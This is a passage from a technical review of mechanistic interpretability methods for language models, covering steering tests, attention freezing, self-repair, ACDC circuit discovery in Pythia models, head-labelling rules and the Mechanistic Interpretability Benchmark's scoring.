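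1. Write down the expected result before intervening, including the strength of the intervention, the prompts, and what would count against the label. Searching over many settings and reporting the best one answers a different question, namely whether any setting works.
2. Replace the group with another one if possible, because damage alone rarely produces a particular new answer. Record how far the new answer leads the next-best candidate as well as whether it appears. Some answers are hard to produce with any features. Birardi and Paulo could hardly ever steer the model to the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, probably because it gave them low probabilities to begin with.
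3. Repeat the intervention with random features that match the group in number and layer, and then with unlabelled features that match it in total influence. The random set controls for general damage, and the influence-matched set controls for having merely picked important features. Each control should get as many attempts as the labelled group.
4. Run everything twice, once with every head's attention weights fixed at their values on the unmodified prompt and once with attention free to change.
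5. Repeat on new prompts, including near misses. Birardi and Paulo suggest prompts that differ from the original only in a concept the model might confuse with the labelled one.

Running the test both with attention frozen and with attention free is unusual, and it would show how many of Birardi and Paulo's failed swaps came from changes in attention.

### Interpreting the two attention settings

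Suppose researchers test four labelled groups in one model, each on 100 new prompts, and the random and influence-matched controls succeed on no more than five prompts in either setting.

| Label of the group | Successes, attention frozen | Successes, attention free |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 80 | 76 |
| correct answer | 10 | 70 |
| Mary | 80 | 30 |
| river | 8 | 6 |

The "Texas" result barely depends on attention, and a difference of four prompts could easily be due to chance. A graph with frozen attention was good enough for this group.

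The "correct answer" features work mainly by changing where heads attend. If researchers move these features from option B to option A, the model usually switches its answer to A, but only when the attention patterns are allowed to change. A graph built with frozen attention patterns might therefore leave these features out. The label is still right, but it would be wrong to add that the features carry the content of the answer.

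The "Mary" group has the expected effect only while attention is frozen, and there are two likely explanations. The intervention may have changed where the heads that normally carry "Mary" attend, so that they no longer read from the altered position. Or those heads may have done what the label implies, while other, previously inactive heads began attending to the original name and restored it, which is called self-repair.

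To separate these explanations, researchers could freeze the attention of only the heads that carried "Mary" on the original prompt. If successes return to about 80, those heads' attention had shifted, and the description of the role should include the group's effect on attention. If successes return only when researchers freeze the other heads instead, the other heads were compensating. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this compensation in Haiku when they froze the heads they were not steering.

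The "river" result is the least informative because the label could be wrong, the intervention could be too weak, or the same information could also be stored elsewhere in the model. Freezing attention doesn't rule out self-repair, because later MLPs can still compensate.

### Self-repair and redundancy

Self-repair also complicates simple ablations. If a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 1, later components have restored the other 2. Reporting the head's direct contribution alongside the total effect of ablating it helps detect this. A large direct contribution with a small total effect suggests self-repair, while small values for both suggest that the head didn't matter to this answer.

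McGrath and colleagues (2023) call this pattern, which the Backup Name Movers also show, the Hydra effect.

Some redundancy exists before any intervention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found that when Llama 2 7B reasons step by step, several parallel routes write the answer at once, each using a different part of the text. If any one route is enough to produce the answer, ablating one of them may change nothing, just as ablating a route that contributes nothing would.

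### Many circuits for one mechanism

Redundancy also affects which components researchers find. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether two different circuits for the same task mean the model has two mechanisms.

The researchers used a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four bands, defined by word frequency in the Pythia models' training data, except in a control condition that mixes the bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words. The rule for finding the answer is the same in every band, so any difference between circuits should come from the words alone.

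To find the circuits they used ACDC, an automatic method that treats attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. ACDC tests one edge at a time by replacing the activation it carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt, in which random words take the place of the repeated ones. It deletes edge *e* from the current circuit *C* if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{C \setminus \{e\}}(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) < \tau$$

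where KL measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, *x* is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted one and $\tau$ is a threshold. Three runs in each of the five conditions, on five models, gave 75 circuits. Each run used newly sampled words.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% |
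| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% |

Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In every model, circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for rare words correctly answered 92.1% of prompts with common words, while the circuits for common words correctly answered only 71.7% of prompts with rare words. From this evidence, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that the model handles rare words differently.

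The transfer test led Bayat Makou and colleagues to the opposite conclusion. They took the edges found in all five conditions as a core, then added the edges found in only one condition *b*. If $\Delta_b$ is the resulting gain in accuracy on *b* itself and $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ the gain on another condition, the transfer efficiency is

$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b} \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

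The edges scored 81% to 97%, whereas edges that served only one band would score near zero. Edges that looked specific to rare words therefore helped with common words nearly as much as with rare ones. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

The band-specific edges were also unstable, with only about 1% appearing in all three runs, compared with 57–82% of the core edges. Most of the difference between bands was therefore the same kind of variation ACDC produces when run twice on one band. In Pythia-1.4B, two such runs share only a little over half their edges, yet the circuits work equally well on each other's prompts.

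In a separate experiment that did not depend on ACDC, the researchers copied the residual stream vector at the last position from one prompt to another, using pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same for both kinds of pair.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected a difference if there were one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention and recall from the table relied on MLPs. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by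 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about zero (−0.056).

The main result also held in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99, although rare words no longer had larger circuits. The evidence covers only one family of fairly small models and two simple tasks. The researchers found small but statistically significant differences between bands in how much shared edges mattered at each token position, and did not test whether these change what the circuits do. They also did not look for differences between features inside a component. Franco and colleagues' ACC++ traces suggest that such differences exist, since the same Name Mover head received different signals on different kinds of prompt. Comparing lists of components can therefore suggest a change in mechanism where there is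 none, or miss a real one.

Anyone who plans to label a circuit should run the discovery method several times and keep only the edges that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. This takes a lot of compute. Their 75 circuits required about 736 GPU-hours.

### Components or connections

The result of testing a circuit also depends on how many edges the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that ACDC selected, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has 50 outgoing edges and ACDC selects two, the source-level test keeps all 50. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies work at about this coarser level.

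In Pythia-1.4B, the core gets 12% of prompts right in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test. In Pythia-70M, the gap is 22 percentage points. The source-level test makes an incomplete circuit look almost perfect because it restores connections that were never part of the circuit.

This matters because a component's role includes what it changes downstream. A source-level test can support the claim that a head belongs in the circuit, but an edge-level test is needed to show that the head passes a name to one particular later head.

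### How the labelling rule changes the labels

Bayat Makou and colleagues assigned head roles from attention at the last position, averaged over prompts. The average weight had to exceed 0.20 on the previous token, 0.30 on the first token, or 0.15 on the earlier occurrence of the current token. The top score, divided by its threshold, also had to be at least 1.5 times the runner-up. When no score met both conditions, they called the head diffuse if its attention was widely spread, and otherwise gave it the role with the highest score, provided that score passed its threshold.

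Suppose a head puts 0.45 of its attention on the first token and 0.25 on the previous one. These scores are 1.5 and 1.25 times their thresholds, so neither role fits clearly better. The head is labeled a first-token head if the rest of its attention is concentrated and a diffuse head if it isn't, and both labels leave out its attention to the previous token.

The choice of rule for identifying induction heads made an even bigger difference. One rule used attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which other studies call the duplicate-token score. By this rule, only 2–6% of heads in each model were induction heads, or about 27 of the 1,088 heads in total. With the usual induction score, which in this task measures attention to the answer, and the same threshold of 0.15, there were 100. In Pythia-1.4B, the number rose from about 7 to 25, and all 25 were in the core.

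Halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the labels. Some broad findings, such as the scarcity of first-token heads in the core, held despite these changes. The label of an individual head is much less reliable, and it means little unless the researcher also states the rule used to assign it.

First-token heads also show that a component outside the core can still matter. Removing their edges from the circuits lowered accuracy by 67 points in Pythia-160M and by 19 in Pythia-410M. Removing the same number of random edges lowered it more, by 89 and 93 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues think these heads probably suppress competing attention signals rather than carry the answer.

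### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most of these studies use their own prompts and scores, which makes their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks scores circuits made of attention heads, MLP layers and the edges between them. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering questions about the colour of an object and school science. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

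The scores start from faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit *C* reproduces:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *N* is the full model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated, and *m* is the difference in logits between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to a fixed counterfactual prompt. Each method must supply circuits of many sizes. If $C_k$ is its circuit with a share *k* of the model's edges, the two scores are

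$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is zero. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 for every circuit with up to half the edges and 1.5 for every larger one. CPR is then 1, the same as if every circuit matched the model exactly, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

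Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit omits components that make the right answer less likely. For example, leaving out the Negative Name Movers should raise CPR but can worsen CMD. CMD is therefore the better metric for someone who wants to label everything the model does on a task.

Small circuits have little effect on either score. The integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of *k*, so circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the range. The Pythia-1.4B circuits above had 2.8% of the edges. A method could therefore score well even if it is poor at finding circuits small enough to label.

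*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, a strong earlier method based on gradients. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the training data, and also changed how they selected the remaining edges. Their CMD was close to that of the best earlier methods on most tasks, but much worse for Llama on questions about colours (0.45 against 0.09). Filtering out unstable edges makes sense given what Bayat Makou and colleagues found, but here the filter and the new selection method together may have removed edges that mattered.

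The benchmark also includes a small model trained to use a known circuit, so the correct edges are known. The score is the probability that a method ranks a true edge above a false one. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71, the lowest of the five methods with published results, although it had the best average performance on the language models. A closely related method scored 0.81. The result suggests that a method can find a circuit that works without correctly identifying the edges the model uses, though one small model is weak evidence.

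None of these scores depends on the assigned roles. Shuffling the role labels of all the heads in a circuit would not change its CPR or CMD.

The benchmark's other track comes closer to testing a role than the first, which scores circuits with both attention and MLP components but ignores their roles. Researchers propose a variable that the model might compute, such as the country a city is in, and identify features of a hidden vector that represent it. They then change those features and check whether the output changes as the variable implies. Mueller and colleagues found that a supervised method, which learns the features from examples of the variable, did best. SAE features did no better than the vector's ordinary dimensions. But this track tests features of hidden vectors, not a group of units spread over a circuit, so neither track tests the role of such a group.

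Birardi and Paulo's swap test might fill part of the gap. They designed it to work with any grouping method, and it requires only that each unit add a known direction to the residual stream. Both Lorsa heads and transcoder features do this, so the test could also be applied to a group containing both.

### How the choice of ablation changes the scores

An ablation replaces an activation with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their transfer test with three replacements: the activation from the corrupted prompt (resampling), zero, and the average over corrupted prompts. Each table cell gives the gain in accuracy from adding one band's own edges to the core, first on that band and then on the others.

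| Model | Resampling | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 | 0.115 / 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

With resampling, edges help their own band slightly more than the others, and the difference is statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the resampling because it disappears when they use zeros instead and is no longer significant when they use averages.

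That seems too confident. With zeros, the three largest models hardly work, so neither gain could be much above zero. With averages, the advantage in those models is 0.048 to 0.069, larger than the 0.016 to 0.028 with resampling, though not significant. The researchers warn in their discussion of verb agreement that a result can be significant under one intervention and not another without the two disagreeing, and the same applies here. There may be a small real difference between the bands, although at least 66% of the gain transfers wherever the figures allow a meaningful comparison.

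The benchmark results show how much the choice of replacement matters when researchers search for a circuit. Arad and colleagues list three versions of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients. The replacement comes from a counterfactual prompt, an average, or "optimal ablation", a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. On indirect objects in GPT-2, the CPR scores were 1.20 with counterfactual prompts, 0.29 with averages and 0.95 with optimal ablation. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B they were 0.26, 0.71 and 0.70, so the counterfactual version went from best to worst. The final evaluation always used counterfactual prompts, which might favour circuits found in the same way, but that can't explain why the counterfactual version did worst in Qwen.

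The counterfactual prompt also determines what the circuit explains. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name in an indirect-object prompt with a random one turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from simply producing the right name. A component that establishes that the answer should be a name would do the same thing on both prompts, so it might not appear in the circuit. Reports of a role found this way should state which prompts were compared.

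### Tests of approaches that include attention

Researchers have tested the methods that take attention into account in very different ways. Some compared a labelled direction with random ones, while others compared graph sizes or description scores, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. No entry in the table compares a labelled group with both matched random controls and influence-matched controls under both attention settings. Kamath and colleagues came closest on attention, because they steered heads with the other heads frozen and also with the other heads free.

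| Approach | Measurement | Models and prompts | Control | Not tested or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution (Kamath and colleagues; Anthropic) | Attention and answers after steering features at chosen heads | Claude 3.5 Haiku; a handful of prompts and 129 two-option questions | 1,000 random feature pairs, for the two-option questions | Whether the roles hold over general text |
| HeadVis (Luger and colleagues) | Attention on ordinary and purpose-written text | Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku; 185 sentences for the odd-one-out head | Chance (20%) for those sentences | How much of each head's behaviour its label covers |
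| Contrastive covariances (Lee and colleagues) | Attention after swapping coordinates along chosen directions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; two tasks | Random directions | Features that nobody specified in advance |
| Query specialists and key hubs (Liu and Deng) | Attention after ablating one feature | Two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B; each feature's most active prompt | Another feature active at the same position | Effects on prompts where the feature is weaker |
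| Sudoku heads (Kniazev and Fijalkow) | Logits of illegal placements after ablation | One Sudoku model | A region the head doesn't specialise in | Legal placements in the head's own region |
| Lorsa (He and colleagues) | How well descriptions of its small heads score | Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs on attention outputs | Whether the original heads attend for the same reasons |
| Complete Replacement Models (OpenMOSS, Neuronpedia) | None in the announcements | Qwen3-1.7B | None | Graph scores and steering of attention units |
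| Chess pathways (Lin and colleagues) | Later features after removing an earlier one, with attention free | Leela Chess Zero; one main position | MLP neurons, for the ratings of features | Language models |
| Sparse fine-tuning (Draye and colleagues) | Heads and query–key pairs needed to explain an edge | GPT-2; ten feature graphs | The original GPT-2 | Whether the original routes information the same way |
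| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | Graph size, task performance after removing signals, and description accuracy | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B | An earlier version of the method; random texts for the descriptions | Features inside MLP layers |
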